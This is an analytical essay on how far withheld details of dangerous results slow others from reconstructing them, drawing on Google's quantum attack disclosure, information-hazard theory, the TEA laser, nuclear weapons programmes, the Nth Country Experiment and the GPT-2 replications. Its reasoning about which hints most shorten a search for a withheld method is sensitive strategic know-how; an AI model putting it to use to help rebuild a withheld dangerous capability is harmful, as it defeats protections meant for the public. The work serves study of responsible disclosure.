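# Rebuilding Withheld Methods from Descriptions of Dangerous AI Results

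## What papers withhold and what they still reveal

Researchers who think a result is dangerous sometimes publish only part of it. They report what they achieved and how well it worked, but deliberately leave out something a reader would need to repeat it. This *withheld detail* may be the computer code, the trained model, the settings or the method itself. The researchers hope to warn people without showing them how to reproduce the result, and whether they succeed depends on how hard it is for somebody else to work out what is missing.

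Google tried this on 31 March 2026 with an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, the mathematics that secures Bitcoin, most other cryptocurrencies and much web traffic. The attack needs a quantum computer far larger than any that exists. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) gives the size of two quantum circuits for the attack. A quantum circuit is a sequence of elementary operations, called gates, on quantum bits, or qubits. One circuit uses fewer than 1,200 error-corrected qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time. The other uses fewer than 1,450 qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates.

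Google kept the circuits secret. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) instead provides a zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, by the co-author Gidney (2026), reports that about two months later a researcher in France published circuits that needed similar resources. Defenders and attackers had both received the numbers that defenders needed for planning. It is not obvious how much more attackers needed or how long they would have taken to find it.

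### A scale of disclosure

Authors have many options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) lists what machine-learning researchers can release separately: a system that runs, a system that others can modify, source code, training data, trained models, and a paper or bare concept at varying levels of detail. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit of companies and research groups, divides a result in much the same way and notes that authors can adjust how much detail a paper gives.

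The most secretive recent disclosure is a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), dated 5 December 2026. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies named neither the algorithm nor the method. The table runs from this statement to releases that omit almost nothing.

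| What outsiders receive | Example |
|---|---|
| Only the news that something was found | Anthropic and OpenAI on weaknesses in unnamed cryptography (December 2026) |
| The target | A security researcher announces a flaw in a named program and keeps the details until the maker has fixed it |
| Performance figures | Google's counts of qubits and gates (March 2026) |
| The main design ideas | DeepMind's slides on AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins (December 2020) |
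| Pseudocode: the steps of a program, written out for human readers | DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3 (May 2024) |
| Code without the data or settings | Google's code for laying out computer chips, without the company's own chip designs (2022) |
| Everything but the weights, the numbers a model has learned | Meta's language model OPT-175B, with open code but weights only for approved researchers (May 2022) |

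Real announcements rarely fit a single row. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the target but said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, that they don't affect the new American standards for resisting quantum computers, and that Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography are unrelated. Each of those reassurances also narrows down where to look. Google's proof revealed two features of the hidden circuits, both of which Babbush and colleagues judged unsurprising.

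Where a release falls on the scale affects who can use it. Ovadya and Whittlestone write that finished software is usable by people with minimal technical skill, while models, training data or code help people who have some skill but no good researchers of their own. They give the example of Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expression in a video as it plays, whose code was withheld. Three years after it appeared, nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product. This is weak evidence that withholding code works, though, because they also point to fierce competition for the engineers who could have built one.

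The table leaves out timing and audience, which Ovadya and Whittlestone treat as separate choices. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages during 2019, the smaller versions first. Anthropic and OpenAI took their cryptographic findings to the US government before telling the public.

### The parts of an AI result

Most of the well-recorded attempts to rebuild something concern machine-learning models, and a model has more parts than a paper usually describes.

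- The *architecture* is the plan of the calculation: which operations turn an input into an output, and in what order.
- The *training data* are the examples the model learns from.
- *Hyperparameters* are settings that the developers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which fixes how strongly each round of correction changes the model.
- The *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. Whoever has the final weights can run the model without training it.
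- *Compute* is the computing power that training uses up. Outsiders can buy it, if they have the money.
- *Prompts* are the written instructions that people give to a finished model. Some results depend on the prompts, and on the program that feeds them to the model, with no new training at all.

Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, describes the usual paper as about eight pages long. Its authors change a familiar architecture or training process, explain why the change helps, and report scores on standard tests. The code serves the same purpose as a biologist's lab notebook. For the trained system, Shevlane writes, "the best description of the model is the model itself". The model may have billions of weights, too many to print in a paper. Researchers customarily uploaded both code and model for anyone to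 download, so withholding them caused a lot of argument.

An author who withholds the code also withholds, perhaps without noticing, dozens of small choices that the text never records. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, argues that written language is a poor replacement for code, because a complex experiment involves a huge number of details and some may be impossible to write down. Such details go missing even when nobody wants to hide anything. One team tried to repeat the results of DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero and found several details missing from the first paper. Another group found that different implementations of the same algorithm gave significantly different results.

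Companies, meanwhile, now disclose less of the information that would easily fit in a paper. In 2022, *Publication decisions for large language models* still found that researchers at leading laboratories had a strong incentive to publish their training process, architecture and hyperparameters. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, reported an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, with training data and training compute among the most opaque subjects. Part of the drop may be due to stricter scoring, because the scorers made several indicators harder to satisfy that year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But they also gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for information about the model itself, which includes its size and architecture.

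The *Research and Development* chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, a yearly survey, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without training code, according to Fudan University's summary of the same survey. Outsiders cannot always tell whether companies withhold these details for safety or for commercial reasons. Partnership on AI warns that companies might protect their intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility".

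### Rerunning, rebuilding and taking another route

A second team that reports the same result may have rerun the original authors' code, rebuilt the system from the written description, or reached the result by its own method. The standard terms do little to distinguish these cases. In *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), ACM, the main professional society in computing, calls a result "reproduced" when an independent group gets it with the authors' materials and "replicated" when the group develops its own. Until that year, ACM had used the two words the other way round, and Gundersen does not distinguish between them.

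Rerunning a paper's code shows that the code works, but it cannot show whether withholding details stops others from getting the result, because a cautious author would withhold the code. Testing that requires *reconstruction*, which means obtaining the same or a similar result independently, without the withheld details, either by rebuilding the method from the text or by finding another one.

Gundersen sorts attempts to reproduce a result by what the second team had: text alone, text and code, text and data, or all three. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) works through an example of the text-and-data type, in which the second team has the original paper and a public collection of handwritten digits, but not the program that learned to read them.

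Gundersen also grades how closely the second result matches the first. In the strictest grade, the outputs are identical, so every image of a digit receives the same label as before. In the middle grade, the outputs differ, but the same analysis, such as a comparison of error rates, leads to the same interpretation. In the loosest grade, the analysis may differ too, and only the conclusion has to be the same. For dangerous results, the loosest grade is usually enough. For example, a thief could use a working quantum attack on Bitcoin even if its circuit differed from Google's.

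Teams that take another route may never have meant to copy anyone. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* examined how other developers came to have models like GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020. It counts a model as a "replication" only if it was trained from scratch on an identical architecture and scores within 2% of the original on the same tests. The study distinguishes replication from incremental research, where a small change to a known method gives something comparable or better, and from multiple discovery, where two groups reach the same idea independently. Incremental research was the most common path. It produced nine comparable models before anyone succeeded in deliberately copying GPT-3, and a count of declared copies alone would have missed them.

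### Measuring delay

Partnership on AI argues that partial release makes the work harder to repeat, which reduces the number of people able to misuse it and can "buy crucial time" for defences. It does not expect partial release to prevent misuse forever. The natural measure of its effect is therefore *delay*, the time between the announcement of a result and the first reconstruction that matches it on a stated metric.

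Delay means little without some company. Four facts are needed for every case:

- what the authors withheld;
- what they disclosed, including anything in their earlier papers;
- how long the first match took and what it cost;
- how close the match came, and on which measure.

OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 and later let people use the model through a paid interface, but did not release the weights. Rethink Priorities puts the first better model, DeepMind's Gopher, 7 months after the paper, and the first successful deliberate copy, Meta's OPT-175B, 23 months after it. Both figures are correct, and which one to use depends on whether the question is when OpenAI lost its lead or when a close copy existed.

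By the same estimates, OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including trial runs, and had a core team of 25 people. Meta spent about $6 million and needed 11 people. Part of the saving came from newer chips, which were up to six times as efficient, and better public software and know-how made the job easier. The main obstacles were compute and skilled staff, while data and ideas were minor ones. Most of those 23 months therefore reflect the cost of the work rather than OpenAI's secrecy.

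The delay gained by withholding can never be measured directly, because it is the difference between the delay that occurred and the delay that would have followed full publication, and only one of these can be observed. Even complete silence would not have prevented rediscovery indefinitely. Rethink Priorities guesses that without the relevant papers, another developer would have found either GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind them in about 6 months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months.

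Announcement and publication dates can mislead about how long others took to match a result. The authors may have had the result long before they announced it. Gidney found the more efficient quantum attack roughly a year before the French circuits appeared, so Google's team had most of a year to itself before anyone outside could start. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their exact discovery dates secret along with their methods. A team can also match a result without telling anyone. DeepMind had Gopher in December 2020 and, by Rethink Priorities' estimate, published about nine months later than it could have. In the meantime, an observer who relied on papers would have thought OpenAI still had its lead.

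### Why some of the cases are harmless

Several of the best-documented reconstructions are in protein prediction and chip design, where fear of misuse was not the main reason details were missing. They are useful because the people who rebuilt the methods recorded which details they lacked, what they tried instead and how their results compared with the original. A missing training setting causes the same trouble whether the developers omitted it for safety, for profit or through carelessness.

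Biologists who want a protein predictor can ask the authors questions, share their failures and divide up the work, which should shorten the delay before someone rebuilds it. A government or criminal group seeking an exploit has fewer colleagues to ask, but it may have more money, and it has good reason to keep its success secret. The first published reconstruction of a dangerous result therefore shows only that somebody had managed it by that date, and others may have done so earlier.

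## How much help is it to know that something works?

Announcing a result reveals that it is possible, even if everything else is kept secret. A credible announcement is therefore an *existence proof*. Some scientists have argued that an existence proof is most of the help a capable team needs. If they are right, withholding the code or method after announcing a dangerous result would delay such a team only slightly.

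### The secret of the atomic bomb

The usual terms come from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom classifies these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A *data hazard* comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without a detailed specification, because a suitably prepared developer may be able to work out the rest. Bostrom adds that the "mere demonstration" that something is possible sometimes makes it more likely that someone will replicate it.

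An *attention hazard* can arise even from facts that are already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces "a vast search task", and anyone who points out the most promising ways shortens the search. Clumsy secrecy can have the same effect, since an adversary who notices somebody hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable and invest more in it. In these terms, authors who announce a result but withhold the code reduce the data hazard and leave the idea and attention hazards largely in place. Bostrom catalogues possible harms but does not estimate how common or serious they are.

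Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication), gives the boldest estimate. His *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a book chapter from the McCarthy years, compares scientists to codebreakers. A codebreaker most needs to know that the message is not gibberish, because senders sometimes mix in meaningless characters to waste an enemy's time. Likewise, Wiener thought the most informative single fact about atomic explosives was that they exist. He estimated that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". Wiener concluded that the possibility of building the bomb was the one secret the United States might have kept, and that it had told all its potential enemies. Other countries would then need "merely a few years" to build their own.

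Wiener gave no calculation for the fifty per cent. Better evidence comes from Henry Smyth, the physicist who wrote the US government's official account of the bomb project, released in August 1945. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Smyth recalled that by 1940 scientists around the world already knew the basic principles, but not whether those principles could produce a bomb of practical military value. Hiroshima settled the question: "This was the great disclosure, an atomic bomb could be made." Smyth thought American publications and Soviet spying had probably mattered little compared with the known principles and the certainty of success. He pointed out that the Soviet Union built the hydrogen bomb very quickly, even though the United States released no official information about it.

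Smyth had a reason to play down the value of details, since he was responding to the question of whether his own report had revealed too many. Even so, he wrote that the major secrets it left out were "of enormous value to men trying to build atomic weapons", and he allowed that continued secrecy might have delayed other countries by a few months, or even a year or two. In 1962 that delay no longer seemed very important to him, but a year or two would matter a great deal to people who have to repair the world's software or replace its cryptography.

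Some Manhattan Project scientists had considered keeping secret even the fact that the bomb worked. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, they reasoned that if the United States never dropped the bomb, even in a test, other countries might assume that the project had failed and not try it themselves. Their opponents replied that the secret would get out anyway, and that somebody would have to account for the two billion dollars spent on it.

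### What changes when the news arrives

Some of the best evidence that knowing something works helps others to build it comes from two sociologists who doubt that written information is enough to build a bomb. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that weapons design depends on knowledge that people have but cannot get from documents. In *Knowing Machines*, a 1996 book that includes a version of the study, MacKenzie grants that later programmes learned from each successful one how hard the task was. He compares the later programmes to children who see an older brother or sister ride a bicycle. Watching does not teach them to ride, but it may stop them from deciding after a few falls that riding is impossible.

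Knowing that something works has its most visible effect on funding. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Soviet intelligence had learned of Western research on the bomb by September 1941. Yet until 1945 the Soviet government was not convinced that a bomb was feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale. Once the Americans had succeeded, it moved abruptly from a modest research effort to a programme of the highest priority. Proof that a bomb could be built was not the only cause of this change, because the Soviet government also felt threatened by the West.

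In the early post-war years, many people in France believed that only a superpower could build a nuclear bomb. Britain's test in October 1952 undermined that belief, and the French government committed to a programme in 1954. China's test in 1964 persuaded developing countries that they did not need to be highly industrialised to build one. In each case, the news was as much about who could build a bomb as about whether anyone could. A result from a small team with a small budget may therefore encourage more imitators than the same result from a giant company.

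Once a group has started, knowing that a result is possible helps it keep going through failures. Gidney, who criticised the secrecy of Google's quantum paper, has illustrated this with the story of George Dantzig, a student who solved open problems because he mistook them for homework.

The news may also direct people to a problem they had ignored, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. How much this helps them depends on what the announcer names. Google named elliptic-curve cryptography, so anyone interested knew where to begin. Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithm, so their announcements provide little of this help.

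Later bomb programmes also saved effort by dropping rival approaches. The Americans, unsure what would work, had pursued several routes at once. Smyth's report disclosed which materials the project had produced, and it was no great secret which designs had worked, so the Soviet team felt safe in concentrating on one route at first. MacKenzie thinks this helped considerably. But the help came from knowing *which* approaches had succeeded, which a bare statement of success would not have revealed. Advocates of the existence-proof argument tend to count such hints as part of the news that something works, which makes the news seem more helpful than it is.

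Finally, knowing that a method works leads more people to search for it. If one group has a 10% chance of finding it within a year, ten groups working independently have a 65% chance that at least one of them will. For a dangerous result, the number of groups searching may matter more than any improvement in one group's chances, because the danger begins as soon as any group succeeds.

### A search in numbers

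An example with made-up numbers shows how news of a success can change the decision to search without changing the search itself. Suppose a group thinks there is a 5% chance that a problem has a solution. A complete search costs 10 and is certain to find the solution if there is one. The solution is worth 100. The expected payoff is 0.05 × 100 = 5, less than the cost, so the group does not search. Then a rival credibly announces success. The expected payoff rises to 100, and the group starts searching.

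A group that thinks its rival's announcement is probably a mistake may still find the search worthwhile, because the search breaks even when the chance of a solution is 10%.

How much the group has learned can be measured in bits, the unit of information theory. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. News of something that had probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is about 4.3 bits for a probability of 5%. Now suppose there are 1,024 possible approaches, exactly one works if the problem has a solution at all, and the group has no reason to prefer any of them. Picking out the right one takes log₂(1,024) = 10 bits. The group needs 14.3 bits in all, and the news has supplied only 30% of them, even though it has completely settled whether to search. Wiener's fifty per cent would be correct on this measure only if the group had originally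 put the chance of a solution at about 1 in 1,000.

Bits also differ in how much work they save. After the announcement, the group still has 1,024 approaches to test, at a total cost of 10. Suppose the rival also lets slip which of 16 equally large families the method belongs to. This hint carries 4 bits, slightly fewer than the announcement did, but it leaves only 64 approaches and cuts the cost of the search to about 0.6. An author who has to announce a result, perhaps because defenders need the warning, cannot prevent a search from starting but can keep it long by withholding such hints.

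The example depends heavily on the 5%. The same search looks different to groups that began with other expectations:

| Chance of a solution before the news | Expected prize before the news | Was the group already searching? | Information in the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | No | 10 bits |
| 5% | 5 | No | 4.3 bits |
| 50% | 50 | Yes | 1 bit |
| 90% | 90 | Yes | 0.15 bits |

If experts already expected a solution, they learn little from the news that one exists, and it doesn't change whether they search for it. The atomic bomb is therefore a limited precedent, because before 1945 governments had doubted that one could be built at all. When a laboratory announces a somewhat better model, or a more efficient version of a known attack, its competitors had usually expected somebody to manage it.

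Even when the prior is high, the news can still help, because people who expect to succeed may give up after repeated failures. In a variant of the example, the group makes separate attempts, each costing 2. If there is a solution, each attempt has a 10% chance of finding it. A group that begins at even odds values its first attempt at 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5 and goes ahead. Each failure lowers its estimate of the chance that a solution exists. After 14 failures, that estimate is about 19%, another attempt is worth slightly less than 2, and the group stops. Even if there is a solution, 14 attempts will miss it 23% of the time. A group that has heard of somebody else's success values every attempt at 10 and continues.

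Real researchers favour some approaches over others, and a surprising success can also change which ones they favour. If competent people have spent years trying the obvious ideas and failed, the method that worked was probably not obvious.

### Skills that papers leave out

A team may know which approach works and still be unable to carry it out. It may lack *tacit knowledge*, which is skill that people learn by practice or personal contact and do not write down. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis quotes the chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, as saying "we can know more than we can tell".

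The best-known study of this question concerns the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at normal atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970. Other laboratories had been trying to raise the pressure, but none had got beyond about half an atmosphere. The Canadians had built the first one two years earlier, despite written and verbal assurances that the principle could not work, and had kept it secret until the announcement. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

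Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the laser spread. Most British scientists first heard of it from a short note in *New Scientist*. By the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to, and Collins interviewed people at all of them. Several had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, sometimes including unpublished reports, but none had succeeded. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. Two attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser also failed.

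In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins later described the kind of detail they were missing. The laser needed a large, heavy capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. The circuit diagram was correct but incomplete, and someone working from it would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, making the connecting lead too long for the laser to work. Anybody who had been to a successful laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the upper electrode.

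Sometimes the missing fact was that a difficulty did not matter. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one had used pieces of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that cooperation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

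Some of the silence was deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which worked well because the visitors did not know what to ask. These laboratories were competing for grants and results, and had no military reason to hide the design from one another.

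Collins says he chose the laser because it suited his argument. The field was new, so nobody had picked up the skills as a student. The work was also experimental, so a missing skill showed up as a machine that did not run. He leaves open the possibility that somebody could reinvent the laser without help. One British government laboratory and one French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version. The study is good evidence that papers alone did not transfer this technique in its early years, but much weaker evidence about what a strong laboratory could have found for itself.

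Nuclear weapons offer a harsher test, because some later programmes had far more than papers. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb, and the Soviet team set out to copy it. The British also tried to make a copy, with the help of people who had worked on the original. MacKenzie gives approximate dates for the five countries with the best-documented programmes:

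| Country | Start of programme | First test | Years | Began by copying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No |

The four later countries all took longer to build a bomb than the United States, even though they knew it was possible and the United States had not. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the amount of experimental work. He had asked for 70 people and ended up needing many times that number. The British planned for fewer than 400 staff in their whole atomic research establishment and had more than 5,000 by the start of 1952. Most of the difficulty was in engineering and manufacture. According to American officials, China later gave Pakistan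 a detailed design that had already passed a test, and the Pakistanis still needed several years.

The dates cannot show how much of the delay came from missing skills. Each country also had to produce the nuclear material, a huge industrial job in itself, and none of them spent as freely as the United States had during the war. MacKenzie therefore refuses to draw any conclusion about how long a design takes. The designers he interviewed may also have had a motive to stress the importance of experience, since it was an argument against banning nuclear tests. The hydrogen bomb does not fit the pattern. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen test, while the Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three. Only France, at eight, was slower. MacKenzie infers that unwritten skill matters less for that step. The later countries also knew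 from the start that a hydrogen bomb was achievable, whereas doubts about the early designs had delayed the Americans.

A second American weapons laboratory, founded at Livermore in California in 1952, had access to all the written knowledge of the first, at Los Alamos, but its first two tests failed. The first explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. The Livermore designers had deliberately tried something new instead of copying a design that worked, so the failures are less clear evidence that documents are not enough than Dennis suggests by presenting them as an excellent example.

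Dennis calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", as opposed to a show stopper. He concludes that it will not stop a determined country, but that it makes early failures more likely and the work slower and more expensive.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 Livermore tested how far public information could take a newcomer towards building a nuclear weapon (National Security Archive, 2025). France had become the fourth country with the bomb in 1960, and American analysts had begun to worry about the "Nth" country, meaning any that might follow.

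The managers chose two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and asked them to produce a credible weapon design using only unclassified sources. A third, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use the laboratory's computers for calculations. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions.

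The managers expected the experiment to take one year, but it took three. Dobson and Selden submitted their final design to a "hypothetical test" in April 1967, then gave secret briefings about it at government agencies. They learned the result only after the last briefing, when James Frank, an experienced Livermore designer, told them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. They might have finished earlier with the easier of two basic designs, but they chose the harder one, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might have cared more about quick results.

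The experimenters compared their position with that of the wartime scientists. Los Alamos had more people, more experience and some of the world's best physicists, but Dobson and his colleagues had "the advantages of knowing that a bomb could be built" and a large scientific literature published since 1945. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two advantages. That would have required a second team with the same literature but no knowledge of Hiroshima, and by 1964 no such physicists could be found. The experiment is also weak evidence of what ordinary physicists could do. Frank put the three in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics, and did not think that just any three physicists could have done it.

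Nobody built the device. The exercise assumed that the imaginary country had the factories and could produce the nuclear material, which had occupied the real programmes for years. The Soviet and British teams still had much to do even though they started with a design that had already worked. The experiment therefore contradicts Collins and MacKenzie less than it first appears to. It shows that three capable people could recover the secret *ideas* from public sources, but not that they could have built the device, which Frank doubted. He told his audiences that a stolen set of blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find understanding much harder to transfer.

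Dobson and Selden also had no way of checking their answer, and a real country in their position would have had to trust its calculations or carry out a test. Somebody trying to rebuild a software attack is in a much better position, because an *automatic checker*, a program that immediately reports whether an attempt works and how good it is, can reject thousands of wrong attempts in the time a physicist needs to set up one experiment. They also have no parts to cast or machine, since code that runs is practically both the design and the device.

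Unwritten skills also tend to get built into products. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. Laboratories at first depended on a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but later they could buy a machine. Better public software similarly helped those who copied GPT-3. But buying equipment does not always help. Iraq began a bomb programme in the mid-1970s, searched the open literature thoroughly and bought much of what it needed from Western companies, but had not succeeded by 1991. Part of the delay was due to an Israeli air raid that destroyed its reactor in 1981, but the programme also lacked skilled people throughout.

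## GPT-2: a described method with the model held back

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company withheld the full model's weights (about 1.5 billion numbers), the training code, and WebText, the collection of web pages used to train the model. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. It did publish a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model, and code for generating text.

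OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the results and publish them. It hoped only to limit how many organisations could do so at first and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

Larger versions followed in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists them as follows. The February paper gives slightly lower parameter counts for the same models.

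| Date | Weights in the released model | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of WebText, a simple detector of machine-written text |
| August 2019 | 774 million | A report on the first six months |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report |

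### Why the architecture needed no guessing

GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers published in 2017. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) explain that it largely copies OpenAI's previous model, GPT, and list the changes. They moved one normalisation step and added another, scaled down some of the starting weights by a stated formula, enlarged the vocabulary to 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), and doubled the length of text the model can read at once to 1,024 tokens. They also give the number and width of the layers for all four model sizes, from 12 layers of width 768 in the smallest to 48 layers of width 1,600 in the largest.

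Those figures account for nearly all the weights. A standard transformer layer of width *d* has about 12*d*² weights, so 48 layers of width 1,600 have about 1.475 billion. The vocabulary adds 50,257 × 1,600, or about 80 million. The total is 1.555 billion, and OpenAI's count was 1.558 billion.

The small model came with working code for the same design as the full model, so researchers did not have to build the network from the paper. Connor Leahy, a student who tried to rebuild the full model, told Shevlane that this code was "basically 80% of what you need". He still had to write the parts that read the data and train the model.

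Radford and colleagues were less exact about training. They tuned each model's learning rate by hand and did not publish the values. They did explain that they collected every web page linked from a Reddit post with at least 3 karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. They removed Wikipedia and any link created after December 2017, and they named the two programs that extracted the text. But they described the rest of the processing, which left about 8 million documents, only as removing duplicates and "some heuristic based cleaning", so a reader could not reproduce the cleaning exactly.

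### Leahy's copy falls short

Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich. In early June 2019 he announced that he had replicated the 1.5-billion-weight model and would release it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) puts the work at about 200 hours and his own spending at €600 to €800. He had never used a transformer before. Google gave him free access to its TPUs, chips designed for machine learning, and he told Shevlane he estimated that this access was worth about $43,000. The final run took around a week on a more powerful machine than OpenAI's.

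He had to guess several settings, including how OpenAI had changed the learning rate during training and how it had used dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network while it learns. The usual method of adjusting the weights needed more memory than he had, so he chose one that used less. He also guessed how OpenAI had joined separate documents, and added a preference for long texts that was his own idea.

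Leahy assumed that similar code and at least as much hardware would produce a similar model. His own tests were faulty, partly because he had let training and test data mix. OpenAI then helped him measure the model properly using perplexity, the standard score for predicting text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The table compares the results in Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) with those that Radford and colleagues published.

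| Model | WikiText-2 (encyclopedia articles) | LAMBADA (last words of passages) | Penn Treebank (mostly news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest | 18.3 | 8.6 | 35.8 |
| GPT-2, smallest | 29.4 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Leahy's model | 43.8 | 109.5 | 202.3 |

Leahy's model did worse on all three tests than the smallest GPT-2, which was about a twelfth of its size and already available to download. He blamed his training setup and hyperparameters, and thought the faults would be easy to fix. Rowan Zellers, who led a similar project called Grover, told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little data and probably missed some important training settings. These small omissions had ruined a week's run on expensive hardware. The copy announced in June, less than four months after the original, was therefore not the first successful copy of GPT-2.

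By then Leahy had also changed his mind about releasing it. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, had described to him in more detail how propagandists might use such a model. This moved Leahy but did not persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that laboratories would one day build far more dangerous systems and should be able to take their time over releasing them. Leahy agreed at once, because he did not want to be the first to break that norm. He published his decision on 13 June, and added in the *Addendum* that even a poor model might save somebody part of the computing needed for a better one.

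OpenAI's secrecy had been part of the attraction. Leahy told Shevlane that the company had turned GPT-2 into "a myth", and that putting something off limits makes it more enticing to people like him.

### OpenGPT-2, step by step

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a much closer copy on 22 August 2019. They had no experience with language models either. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how they did it.

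The students began with the code for Grover, which researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to study machine-written fake news. In May the Grover team had held back its largest models, as OpenAI had, but unlike OpenAI it had published its training code. Grover had been trained on news articles along with details such as their headlines, so the students changed the code to train on plain text, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. They left the hyperparameters, which Leahy had to guess, almost unchanged from Grover's tested values.

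The students next rebuilt the training data from OpenAI's selection rule, starting from an existing public program for collecting the pages:

1. They took links from a public archive of Reddit and kept those with more than three approving votes, a slightly stricter rule than OpenAI's.
2. They dropped links to videos, PDFs and other files without usable text, and removed Wikipedia.
3. They extracted the text with one of the two programs that OpenAI had named, and kept only pages in English.
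4. They broke each document into short runs of five units, compared these runs, and removed documents that overlapped too much with others.
5. They deleted documents shorter than 128 tokens, which tended to be less coherent.
6. They turned the text into tokens with the encoder that OpenAI had released alongside its small models.

The students called the collection OpenWebText and published it. They could not tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's, and the GPT-2 researchers did not answer their questions. OpenAI published a sample of 260,000 WebText documents, but too late to guide the cleaning. The shortest document in the sample had 40 tokens and the longest had 1,024, whereas the students had set a higher minimum and no maximum.

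Training the model took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google again provided free. The whole project used about $500,000 worth, according to Shevlane, because the students trained ten models with different data and settings. The first turned out to be the best, so most of the computing was wasted. Gokaslan thought that someone willing to wait more than a month could train a copy for under $10,000. Gokaslan said Google provided the computing because models like GPT-2 were then much easier to train on its chips than on Nvidia's, and papers about them were good advertising. Google asked the students to release the model quietly.

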